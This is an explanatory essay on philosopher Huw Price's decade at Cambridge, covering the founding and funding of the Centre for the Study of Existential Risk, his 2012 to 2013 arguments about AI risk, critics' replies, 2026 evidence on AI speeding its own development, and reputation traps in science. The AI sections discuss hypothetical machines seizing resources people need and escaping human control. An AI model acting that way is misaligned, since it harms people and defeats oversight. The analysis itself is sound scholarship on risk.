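# Huw Price at Cambridge, 2011 to 2021: existential risk and the future of artificial intelligence

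## Founding and funding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2011 to 2021

Huw Price is an Australian philosopher of physics and language who was Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at the University of Cambridge from October 2011 until he retired from the chair in 2020. During that time he helped start two research centres concerned with the long-term effects of technology. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) grew out of CSER, and Price was CFI's Academic Director from its launch in 2016 until October 2021.

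Little in Price's earlier career suggested that he would work on existential risk. As an undergraduate in Australia, he was more or less set on pure mathematics until he met the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor, and he came to Cambridge to study in autumn 1977, as he recalled in *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*. By 2011 he was Challis Professor of Philosophy at the University of Sydney and founding director of its Centre for Time, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER lists *Facts and the Function of Truth* (1988) and *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996) among his books. His Cambridge chair, in the Faculty of Philosophy, is named after Bertrand Russell, the logician who studied and taught at Trinity College, where Price also became a fellow.

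Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, defined an existential risk as one that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He gave this definition in about 2017 to Richard Sergay, a journalist who interviewed the centre's leaders for one of its funders. In the same series, Price defined it more loosely as a risk of the end of the species, or of the loss of high-tech civilisation and a return to the dark ages. The two definitions differ slightly, because a dark age might end. Price explained the special weight of extinction with the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that most people underestimate how much worse it would be for a disease to kill everybody than to kill 98 per cent of humanity. Killing the last two per cent also removes everyone who would have come after them, possibly many billions of people. But Price did not want CSER's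 researchers to strictly separate existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, because the two raise such similar questions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, unlike IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat a grandmaster but could not play checkers. I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that if machines become able to design better machines, those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence quickly falls behind.

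### From a taxi to an announcement

On 30 August 2011 Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, gave a talk on AI at a physics conference in Copenhagen run by the Foundational Questions Institute. An audience member described it the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and he wished more people would think about the danger. The blogger thought AI was much further off than Tallinn believed, and did not find it obvious why people should worry if a more intelligent species took over without making anyone suffer.

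Price, then weeks away from starting at Cambridge, shared a taxi with Tallinn to the conference dinner. In *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Hebden (2015) reports Price's account of the ride. Realising he was sitting next to a founder of Skype, Price asked him what he did these days. Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time getting others to take the danger from AI more seriously. He also compared his chances of dying in an AI accident with his chances of dying of cancer or heart disease. In an essay on CSER's website, Price says Tallinn rated the chances as equal. In the version Price gave the University of Cambridge, Tallinn thought the AI accident more likely, at least "in his pessimistic moments". The worry caught Price's attention because it came from somebody so successful in the computer industry.

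The two met privately soon afterwards. Back in Cambridge, Price spoke to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture so that all three could meet. Hebden does not date the lecture, but it was almost certainly the one Tallinn gave for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reported that lecture on 7 February 2012. Tallinn argued that nobody knows the probability that AGI will end in catastrophe, but that it is above zero, so the risk deserves attention. During that visit the three men agreed to set up a centre.

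The planning took the spring. Price dates the start of CSER, "at least online" in Hebden's phrase, to the launch of its website in June 2012. On 5 August he and Tallinn published an essay on the danger from AI, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). The university announced the project in November, and *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) reported the announcement on Sunday 25 November. The article still called the centre "proposed", and the university likewise wrote that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together "to propose a new centre". Cambridge later gave November 2012 as the founding date, which is reasonable for the public launch, though the centre did not yet physically exist.

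Tallinn brought the original worry and, before long, the first money. Rees brought standing. He was Astronomer Royal, a former President of the Royal Society and a former Master of Trinity, and he had been writing about catastrophic risk since *Our Final Century* (2003). Without him, Price and Tallinn might well have founded an institute for AI risk. Hebden reports that under Rees's influence CSER quickly took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well. Price contributed a Cambridge chair and a willingness to connect people. He told Sergay that he was no specialist in any of the sciences CSER looked at, and described his role as "an enabler", or as "academic engineering", which meant building the communities of researchers that such problems would need.

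### A centre without premises

The announcement attracted a lot of attention, although the centre had no building, research staff or long-term funding. Price and his co-founders recruited an advisory board of eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, partly to make the subject look respectable. The centre still needed money for salaries, and Ó hÉigeartaigh complained to Hebden about the misconception that a university simply hands over money once famous people found a centre there.

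Ó hÉigeartaigh was responsible for finding the funding. He had a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin and was managing research at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Price approached the group after the announcement, and Ó hÉigeartaigh began helping CSER that same month. In January 2013 they submitted their first large grant application to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of frontier research. "A New Science of Existential Risk" proposed a five-year programme with Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as joint investigators.

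The bid passed two rounds, and CSER reported that the reviewers ranked it highly, but the council did not select it in the final assessment. It had been a long shot, since CSER was requesting a great deal of money for a field that was hardly a discipline. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that with about £5 million, the centre would have carried out the application's plan for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. The council did fund other work on the subject. In August 2015 the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced a grant from the council to Bostrom for a separate project on how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats.

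In the meantime CSER relied on gifts. Beckstead recorded the sums, though he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and warned readers that he might have gone easy on his colleague. Tallinn gave £60,000 in seed funding, which CSER spent on travel, workshops, a website, a little administrative help and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. The same sum would have paid for roughly one researcher for one year at the Oxford institute, where each cost around £55,000 a year with bare essentials. CSER had received another £24,000 and a promise of £50,000 a year for three years, but the promised money was still about £20,000 a year short of the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. CSER also named two new donors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an angel investment fund in New York.

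In 2013, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and give it logistical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager while keeping his Oxford job, and in April 2014 he was increasing his time on CSER from 30 to 80 per cent. Beckstead noted that Price was "taking the lead" among the founders, but all three had other full-time jobs. According to his curriculum vitae, Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's Executive Director from October 2014 and remained at Oxford until April 2015.

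Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed a case study on existential risk to the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. In September 2014 CSER co-organised a meeting on extreme technological risks with German policymakers and research leaders. In March 2015 it opened a monthly seminar series with a debate about experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets.

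Hebden was there, and the exchange shows the kind of question CSER wanted scientists to consider. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, accepted that an accidental release was unlikely but said the resulting pandemic could kill more than a billion people. Multiplying the probability by the death toll, he calculated that each laboratory doing such research for a year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He thought the work too dangerous even if his figure was off by a factor of a thousand. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who co-wrote one of the original studies, answered that without the experiments nobody would know which mutations mattered, or whether it was worth spending millions to prepare for a pandemic that could arise naturally.

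### The Templeton grant

A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation turned CSER into a research centre. The foundation's grant record, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, lists $2,744,668 for the three years from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as project director. Ó hÉigeartaigh's curriculum vitae lists the project at £1.8 million, thirty times Tallinn's seed money. He told Sergay that the foundation's support had been "absolutely central", because traditional funding bodies do not readily back such speculative, interdisciplinary research.

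The aim was a general method for handling dangers from any new technology. CSER's stated working hypothesis was that studying these risks together, in one centre with close links to technologists and policymakers, would reveal things that separate specialists miss. In autumn 2015, CSER advertised for researchers on three of the programme's subprojects: evaluation, the culture of science, and responsible innovation. The other two appear to have been horizon scanning and decision theory for AI, to judge from Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the work of the grant's five postdoctoral researchers.

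| Subproject | What it asked | People working on it in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of extreme risk | Where does cost-benefit analysis break down, and how should anyone weigh future generations and tiny probabilities of huge losses? | S. J. Beard, Partha Dasgupta |
| Extreme risk and the culture of science | Do the habits of science suit it badly to managing such risks, and could small changes help? | Adrian Currie, Huw Price |
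| Responsible innovation | How can developers of powerful technologies become more alert to risk without losing the will to innovate? | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Martin Rees |
| Horizon scanning | How can experts' judgements be gathered and combined to spot threats early? | Bonnie Wintle, William Sutherland |
| Decision theory and AI | How would an advanced AI make choices, described mathematically and without assuming that it thinks like a person? | Yang Liu, Huw Price |

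CSER now paid for half of Price's time as its Academic Director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for it full time. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016 and also spun off CFI, which was to open that October. He wrote that most of the grants did not allow him to hire administrators or fundraisers, so the centre was short of the people who could win the next grant. Without new money, its funding would end in September 2018, along with the Templeton project.

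The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a follow-on project, "A Science of Global Risk", and described the 2015 programme as the pilot for it. Catherine Rhodes, who had managed the first Templeton project since 2016, was CSER's Executive Director from 2019 to 2021. She later edited a book on the programme, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (2024). Price contributed a chapter on risk and scientific reputation.

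### What the centre had done by 2021

The fullest account of CSER's output in Price's decade is the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study that its philosophers submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities' research and helps determine their public funding. Departments write these case studies to show that their research has had effects outside universities, so *Existential Risk* is the university's argument for its own impact.

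The safest claims are the counts of two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and more than 60 visitors. Among the publications, the university gives most space to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, states and propagandists might exploit AI. It grew out of a workshop that CSER ran with the Future of Humanity Institute. A House of Lords committee cited it, as did a report from a programme led by American security agencies. It recommended, among other things, that AI researchers consider possible misuse before publishing. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publication of some results, and the university attributes the delay to the report. The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, and not from OpenAI, so there is better evidence for the order of events than for the report having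 caused the delay.

The case for CSER's influence on Parliament is stronger. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and two co-authors published a paper on how British policymaking might represent people not yet born. They recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body of MPs and peers with a shared interest. CSER researchers then set one up with sympathetic members of both Houses, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations held five events in Parliament on technological risk and opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. Its co-chair, Lord Bird, led a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and CSER researchers advised on the draft. He confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft would have existed without the centre. He and the group's coordinator were allies of CSER, but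 the steps from the published recommendation to a functioning group are few and easy to trace.

Some of the other claims are overstated. The university credits CSER with a Vatican workshop on sustainability that Dasgupta co-organised in May 2014 and, through it, with some influence on Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Dasgupta chaired CSER's management committee from 2014, according to a curriculum vitae hosted by Columbia University. But in May 2014 CSER had no research programme and was still looking for money to hire its first postdoctoral researcher. The credit surely belongs to Dasgupta for his long work on the economics of the environment.

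The case study names Price as a founder but hardly mentions him after that, and none of the six publications it lists is his. Shahar Avin was the first-named CSER author on the malicious-use report, Haydn Belfield was the link with the parliamentary group from 2019, and Beard wrote up the group's events. Price's contribution came earlier and is harder to measure. He made the introduction that brought the founders together, led the effort while CSER had no staff, directed the Templeton grant, and did research with Liu and Currie. Without the grant, few of the others would have had the CSER jobs in which they did their advisory work.

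### CSER in 2026

CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, at 16 Mill Lane. The institute's staff page lists Sonja Amadae, Professor of International and Global History, as CSER's director. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the five-year directorship that Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. Its *University of Cambridge* grant page also lists a recommended award of $1 million to CSER.

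The centre has also become an established part of the university. It contributes to a master's course in Global Risk and Resilience, and the University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor in that subject to join CSER by September 2026, on a fixed term. In April 2026 CSER was hiring for Evidence Exchange, a programme funded by the state funder UK Research and Innovation, according to the university's advertisement *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). The programme is meant to give public servants and civil servants new ways to access academic research.

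## Price's argument that machine intelligence could be dangerous, 2012 and 2013

While CSER still had no staff or premises, Price made the public case for worrying about AI in two short essays. He wrote the first, *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?*, with Tallinn. It appeared in August 2012 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Price (2013) gave his own version of the argument in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, which appeared in the *New York Times* the following January. Both essays build on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Neither uses mathematics or estimates the probability of disaster.

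Price was careful about how much he claimed. In their joint essay, he and Tallinn attribute most of the alarming statements to unnamed "pessimists" and speak for themselves mainly at the end, where they ask for research. In the *New York Times*, Price said he had no great expertise on AI and had not yet seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He also mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who found AI risk far-fetched and worried much more about designer bacteria. But Price thought intelligence was nearing the point of escaping the limits of biology, and he knew of no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through it well.

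### The bar and the curve

Price and Tallinn began with AI's poor record. The field had gone through several "AI winters", when promised abilities failed to appear and funding was cut, and some people concluded that machines would never match human intelligence. Price and Tallinn replied that sceptics once had the same grounds for doubting heavier-than-air flight, although birds showed that it was possible. They argued that brains show the same for intelligence. Evolution has fitted human-level intelligence into a skull, so anyone who thinks machines can never reach that level has to explain why engineers cannot do the same.

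They pictured human intelligence as a horizontal bar and the progress of computers as a rising curve, and wrote that the two "seem destined to intersect". Their evidence for the curve was Moore's law, by which computing power on a chip doubles every two years, and a growing list of tasks that machines did better than people, including chess, trivia games and financial trading.

Rapid growth in chip speed doesn't show that machines will reach human intelligence, because the growth could level off first. Chip speed is also a poor measure of how close machines are, because it shows how much computation is available and not whether anybody knows what program to run. Price and Tallinn partly conceded this when they said that nobody could tell the size of the gap, since nobody knew exactly what separated human thought from the machine learning of the day. The existence of brains is a good answer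 to anyone who says machines will never reach human intelligence, but growth in chip speed is much weaker evidence about when they might.

### Why programming matters most

Most of the tasks on the 2012 list looked harmless, though computers had caused a few glitches in financial markets. But Price and Tallinn thought that some abilities mattered far more than others, above all those that control the speed and direction of technological progress. Writing software is the obvious example. Once computers program better than people, Good's intelligence explosion can begin, because progress no longer depends on how fast people think and talk to each other.

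Tallinn was lecturing on the same theme that summer, and Price (2012) advertised his Sydney talk to other philosophers in *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July*. Tallinn concentrated on technology because, as the University of Cambridge summarised his view, it had largely replaced evolution as the force that shapes the future. If so, machines that took over technological progress would also take over shaping the future.

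The weak point is an unstated assumption that progress depends mostly on better software. AI research also needs experiments, chips and data, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The essay does not discuss any of this, so it gives a reason to expect some acceleration but not an explosion.

### Indifferent machines

Price and Tallinn thought an intelligent machine might be indifferent to people, caring about them as much as a driver cares about the insects on the windscreen. They argued that people care about love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history they share with other animals but not with computer programs. By default, an intelligent machine would therefore have no reason to share human values or oppose them. Price and Tallinn did not expect machines to hate people, because hostility is also an animal emotion.

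Their main example was the gorilla. Gorillas are dying out mainly because humans control the environment in ways that harm them, and very little of this comes from ill will. The comparison is a good answer to the idea, familiar from films, that the danger is a robot turning on its makers. It is weaker as a forecast, because gorillas did not design humans, whereas AI developers choose what to build and can test a machine before they rely on it. Price needed to explain how developers trying to make a helpful machine would end up with an indifferent one.

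The essays only sketch how a machine could become dangerous. In the *New York Times*, Price mentioned "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals, such as producing IKEA furniture, which work out that they could produce vastly more by seizing resources that people need to survive. "Dumb" describes only the goal, since the machine itself would have to be extremely clever. The largest gap in Price's argument is that he did not explain why the machine's owners would give it such a crude goal, or why they would fail to notice the mistake in time.

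He and Tallinn thought that caution made sense even with gaps like this. Bomb squads send expensive robots to examine suspicious packages, although they know that very few are bombs. AI would deserve similar care even if the risk were very small, and in 2012 nobody knew enough to say that it was. (Price later developed a general rule about unlikely disasters.) Bomb squads do have the advantage of having seen many packages before and knowing what to do with them. But Price and Tallinn were asking only for research, which is cheap enough that a small or unknown risk justifies it. Such a risk would not by itself justify halting AI development, which they did not propose. They also found some cause for optimism in the comparison, because people were still building AI and could make it safer.

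Price also borrowed a gentler comparison from Tallinn, about seat belts. Wearing one is sensible even though accidents are rare and the belt occasionally makes things worse. Yet many people don't wear one in taxis, perhaps because they are optimistic, think caution isn't cool, or don't want to hurt the driver's feelings.

### Three propositions

In the *New York Times* Price started further back, by asking why human intelligence is the way it is. He rested his case on three propositions:

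1. Human intelligence is highly contingent. Its level and general shape are the result of biological limits and accidents.
2. It is nevertheless essential to human beings. It more or less makes them who they are, and it explains their success.
3. Technology is likely to offer ways around the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on little energy, and evolution had to produce it by modifying what already existed. Engineers work under different limits. Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, whose height and shape have changed little in the hundreds of generations that people have lived on it. Technology might now reshape the mountain or raise higher ones next to it.

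The contingency of human intelligence is hard to dispute, but it does not show how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Price admitted that evolution might have reached a maximum. His claim that intelligence is essential combines two ideas. One is that intelligence explains why humans dominate other species. If so, a more intelligent rival could end that dominance, and the argument about danger needs this idea. The other concerns whether people with technologically altered minds would still be "us", which is a separate question, and somebody could find that prospect attractive. The argument depends mostly on the claim about technology, in which "likely" is Price's judgement.

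If all three propositions are true, something that has stayed fixed throughout human history is about to change, and people have little experience to guide them. Price wrote that it was "far from clear" that this was good news. He did not say that the change would be for the worse, and the propositions do not imply that it will be. When the University of Cambridge interviewed him about a possible "Pandora's box" moment, he said that nobody could predict one with certainty, and that this was the point. His argument gives good reason to think that people lack grounds for confidence, but it does not help anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe, even roughly.

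### Price's replies to objectors

Price expected the most resistance to the idea that machines could equal human intelligence. Some critics complained that nobody can say what intelligence is. He told them to think about what it does. He argued that humans are much better than other species at controlling their environment, and that a machine that was better still would be worrying whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

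Price's appeal to "control" is a sensible way to avoid a long argument about a word. A commenter on *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the philosopher David Chalmers had already done the same thing more precisely. Chalmers needed only a capacity that can amplify itself, machines with more of it than people have, and a link between that capacity and things people care about. "Control" is vaguer. Price defended it by observing that machines already control things, since they drive cars. But someone else chooses where a self-driving car goes, so the car has very little of the control that made humans dominant.

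Other critics thought that human minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price was willing to suppose that machines would never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he asked why they would need to if all they had to do was control the planet more effectively than people. For the same reason, his argument does not depend on machines being conscious, although Loveless had described AGI as machines with self-awareness when reporting on Tallinn's Cambridge lecture.

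He then gave a two-part answer to people who thought AI would stall. One part, the "blow to the head", is that biology's method of producing intelligence can be inspected. Most of it happens in "the glop inside our skulls", and anyone who understands the glop knows in principle how to do it artificially. Price conceded that human beings might not be able to understand it for the foreseeable future, but asked whether his opponents would bet their grandchildren on that.

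In the "blow from below", Price challenged critics to say how far up the mountain AI could climb, for example to the abilities of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, he asked what biology did next that no machine could possibly do, and he had no idea what the answer might be. This argument is effective against people who believe in an absolute barrier, but much less effective against someone who thinks that every step is possible and that the whole climb will take a thousand years. AI has also not climbed in the same order as evolution, since computers could beat grandmasters at chess long before a robot could move around a cluttered room as well as a mouse.

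### Early critics

Some of the best objections came before either essay, from people who had heard Tallinn speak. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, her 2011 post about his Copenhagen talk, that a really intelligent species would see that life is precious, because it takes time and resources to create. She wrote that species destroy life through negligence or stupidity, so the safest AI would be a very intelligent one.

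The gorillas are a fair answer to this, since they are disappearing even though plenty of people understand that they are precious. A commenter called Mitchell gave Hossenfelder the example of a "paperclip maximizer", a machine that values only paperclips and takes the Earth apart to make them. She replied that such a machine would discover the benefits of diversity, since varied systems cope better with disturbances. Perhaps it would, but the only diversity it needed might be among its paperclip factories.

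Price had no real answer to her other question, why a painless succession should worry anyone. He appealed to his readers' concern for their grandchildren and assumed without argument that the survival of human beings, or of something recognisably descended from them, was worth protecting. Most readers would agree with him.

Tallinn's Cambridge lecture in early 2012 met similar doubts. The technology writer John Naughton, in *Are we really “evolution's biggest mistake”?*, described the audience as "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener suggested that computers could not understand context and that researchers should make sure they never did. That would require every AI developer in the world to hold back, and Price later compared the people steering technology to a very large, badly organised committee.

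Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy thought that an advanced AI would be in no hurry and would look for better resources than the Earth's, for instance on the gas giants. He was more afraid of ordinary insecure software, such as a successor to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, and he called AGI an unfortunate distraction. His first argument is weak reassurance, because an AI heading for the gas giants would still have to start with the Earth's resources. His point about priorities is stronger, because insecure software could have been the more urgent problem in 2012 even if Price is right about AI in the long run.

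Three days after the *New York Times* essay appeared, Eyal Dechter (2013) wrote in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and he felt that this made his pessimism about the technology informed. He commented on the passage about the glop. But Price had already accepted that the problem might prove too hard, and months of difficulty with one method are little evidence of what other methods will achieve.

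The LessWrong discussion was friendlier. The person who started it found nothing in the essay that was new to the forum, but was glad to see the subject reach a wider public. Another participant praised Price for understanding that an AI could be dangerous without malice, and for leaving out *Terminator*. That assessment seems fair. Price had few original ideas about AI, but he explained the existing ones clearly and did so as a Cambridge professor.

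### The argument in 2026

The only date in the 2012 essay is the middle of this century. It came from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in which the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that by then people might be able to scan a human brain and reproduce its performance on a computer. When Price spoke to the university, he said only "this century or next".

Machine learning systems learned to program decades before that date, and nobody had to copy a brain to build them. Companies trained neural networks on huge amounts of text and code, and by 2026 the resulting models were writing a large share of the software at leading AI firms. Price's example of a blow to the head was a poor guide to how this would happen, because engineers didn't have to understand the brain before they built something that could do much of its work. But the sceptics of 2011 to 2013 look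 more mistaken. Hossenfelder had expected a long delay because she thought a machine would have to run stably for years while it learned how the world works. One of her commenters objected that it could take in Wikipedia in seconds, which is much closer to what happened.

There is now some direct evidence about machines speeding up their own development. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the AI company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent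 of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also reports a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though this may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

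Good's loop still includes people. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's view that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that cannot be sped up, even instant coding will at most double the output. Price and Tallinn left out this bottleneck in 2012. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

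Price and Tallinn were therefore largely right about why programming mattered. Their claim about indifference is harder to judge, and METR's measurements of speed do not test it. They assumed that machines would have no share in human history, but language models learn from an enormous record of it. This training gives the models detailed knowledge of what people value, but does not necessarily make them care about it.

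The worry has become much more common inside the AI industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

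## Scientific reputation and neglected risks, 2015 to 2023

When Price and Rees were planning CSER in spring 2012, warnings like Amodei's were still slightly embarrassing among academics. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalled telling Rees that some of the subjects they wanted the centre to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. Serious risks might be neglected because of their poor reputation. The founders decided to counter this with the standing of Cambridge and of their eminent supporters. A respectable centre could make fringe subjects acceptable to study, and researchers could then find out which of them deserved attention.

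The plan is based on the assumption that concern about reputation sometimes stops scientists from studying subjects they ought to study. Price spent much of the next decade explaining how this happens, using the awkward example of cold fusion.

### How a reputation trap works

Price described the "reputation trap" in an essay for the online magazine Aeon in December 2015. The trap begins when a surprising claim fails early and in public, and scientists conclude that the subject is disreputable as well as mistaken. After that, anyone who examines it with an open mind also loses standing, so able researchers keep away and journals decline to review papers. Hardly anyone listens to new evidence, because the people presenting it already have a bad reputation. The silence of respectable scientists then looks like further proof that there is nothing to find. Price thought there was also a "meta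 trap", because scientists put their own reputations at risk even by asking whether a subject has been wrongly ruled out.

The Caltech physicist David Goodstein noticed another effect in 1994, as Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) recount in *Gatekeeping*. Researchers in an outcast field feel under siege, so they avoid criticising each other for fear of helping their enemies, and crackpots flourish. This makes the trap harder to escape, but it is also a problem for Price's argument. A field that has gone years without proper criticism probably contains more bad work than it did at the start, so its bad reputation is better deserved and outsiders aren't irrational to rely on that reputation.

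Price did not want to abolish reputation traps, because he thought they help keep science's shared frameworks stable. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists do most of their work within such a framework, or paradigm, and rarely question it. Failed fringe proposals vastly outnumber those that later won acceptance, and scientists who gave every one a full hearing would get little else done. When the consensus is wrong, scientists usually correct it in the end. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Patients waited longer than necessary for better treatment, but the mistake was not ruinous. Price worried about mistakes that would be ruinous, such as ignoring a maverick who had spotted a new way a pandemic could start.

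The Templeton subproject on the culture of science examined this danger. The philosopher Adrian Currie, who worked on it with Price, gave an explanation that does not depend on ridicule. His *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to the accepted ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. He argues that scientific careers reward cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs and grants, and funders like predictable results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there. Only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so few can risk making their prospects worse.

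If Currie is right, ending the ridicule of unusual risks would only partly fix scientists' neglect of them. He accepts that cold searches may suit most of science. But new technologies could create dangers with no precedent, leaving researchers little past data to search methodically.

In April 2017 CSER held a workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science, together with a Dublin project on disagreement among experts. The organisers asked whether science could make a "Maverick Room" for useful dissenters. They invited several researchers who felt that reputation had hindered their work on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

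### What is at stake in an error

The philosopher Heather Douglas also spoke at the workshop, and Price took the ethical part of his argument from her. A false negative means dismissing a real danger or opportunity, and a false positive means taking an unreal one seriously. Douglas points out that people sensibly tolerate different errors in different settings, even when the evidence is equally uncertain. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending a real case home could kill the patient. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

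Douglas rejected the idea that society should spare scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors. Everyone else has to think about them, which is why reckless driving is an offence even when nobody gets hurt. Price concluded that critics of a fringe claim can be reckless even if the claim later proves false.

Price states the resulting rule in words, but it is easy to write as a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if everyone ignores it, and *C* the cost of investigating. Investigation is worthwhile when

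*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

This example uses invented figures, not Price's. A study costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a particular accident. If the accident would cost £10 million, the study is worth paying for only when the chance of the accident is above 1 in 10. If the accident would cost £100 billion, that threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. If the study had only a 10 per cent chance of preventing the £100 billion accident, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000, which is still very low.

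### Cold fusion as a test case

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had loaded palladium electrodes with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than chemistry could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed, and within months most physicists considered the claim disreputable. Cold fusion is not a catastrophic risk, but the world badly needed clean energy. Price argued that missing something good can be as harmful as meeting something bad, just as a hungry crew can die by sailing past an island as well as by hitting an iceberg.

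Price's interest began in 2011 with a friend's joke on Facebook about the number of laws of physics being broken in Italy. One group there had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed that his "E-Cat" reactor produced useful amounts of heat by cold fusion. The friend, a physicist, thought the neutrino result more believable because respectable scientists had measured it. Price thought Rossi's claim more believable because it required only an unnoticed way to release energy that everyone agrees is there. They bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result soon proved to be an error caused by a loose optical lead.

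By December 2015 Price thought Rossi was doing well. His Aeon essay cited two tests by Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent, and reports of a one-megawatt plant running in Florida. He acknowledged that fraud or a large measurement error might explain everything, but considered both increasingly unlikely. He proposed a large prize for the first reliable replication of Fleischmann and Pons's results, as the opposite of a reputation trap.

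The biologist Jerry Coyne answered that month in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He argued that scientists had rushed to replicate the 1989 result and failed, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. He said there was already an "anti-reputation trap", because the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. Coyne was also suspicious that Rossi would not let anyone take his device apart. He cited the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had pointed out that Rossi himself helped put the fuel in and take it out during a supposedly independent test.

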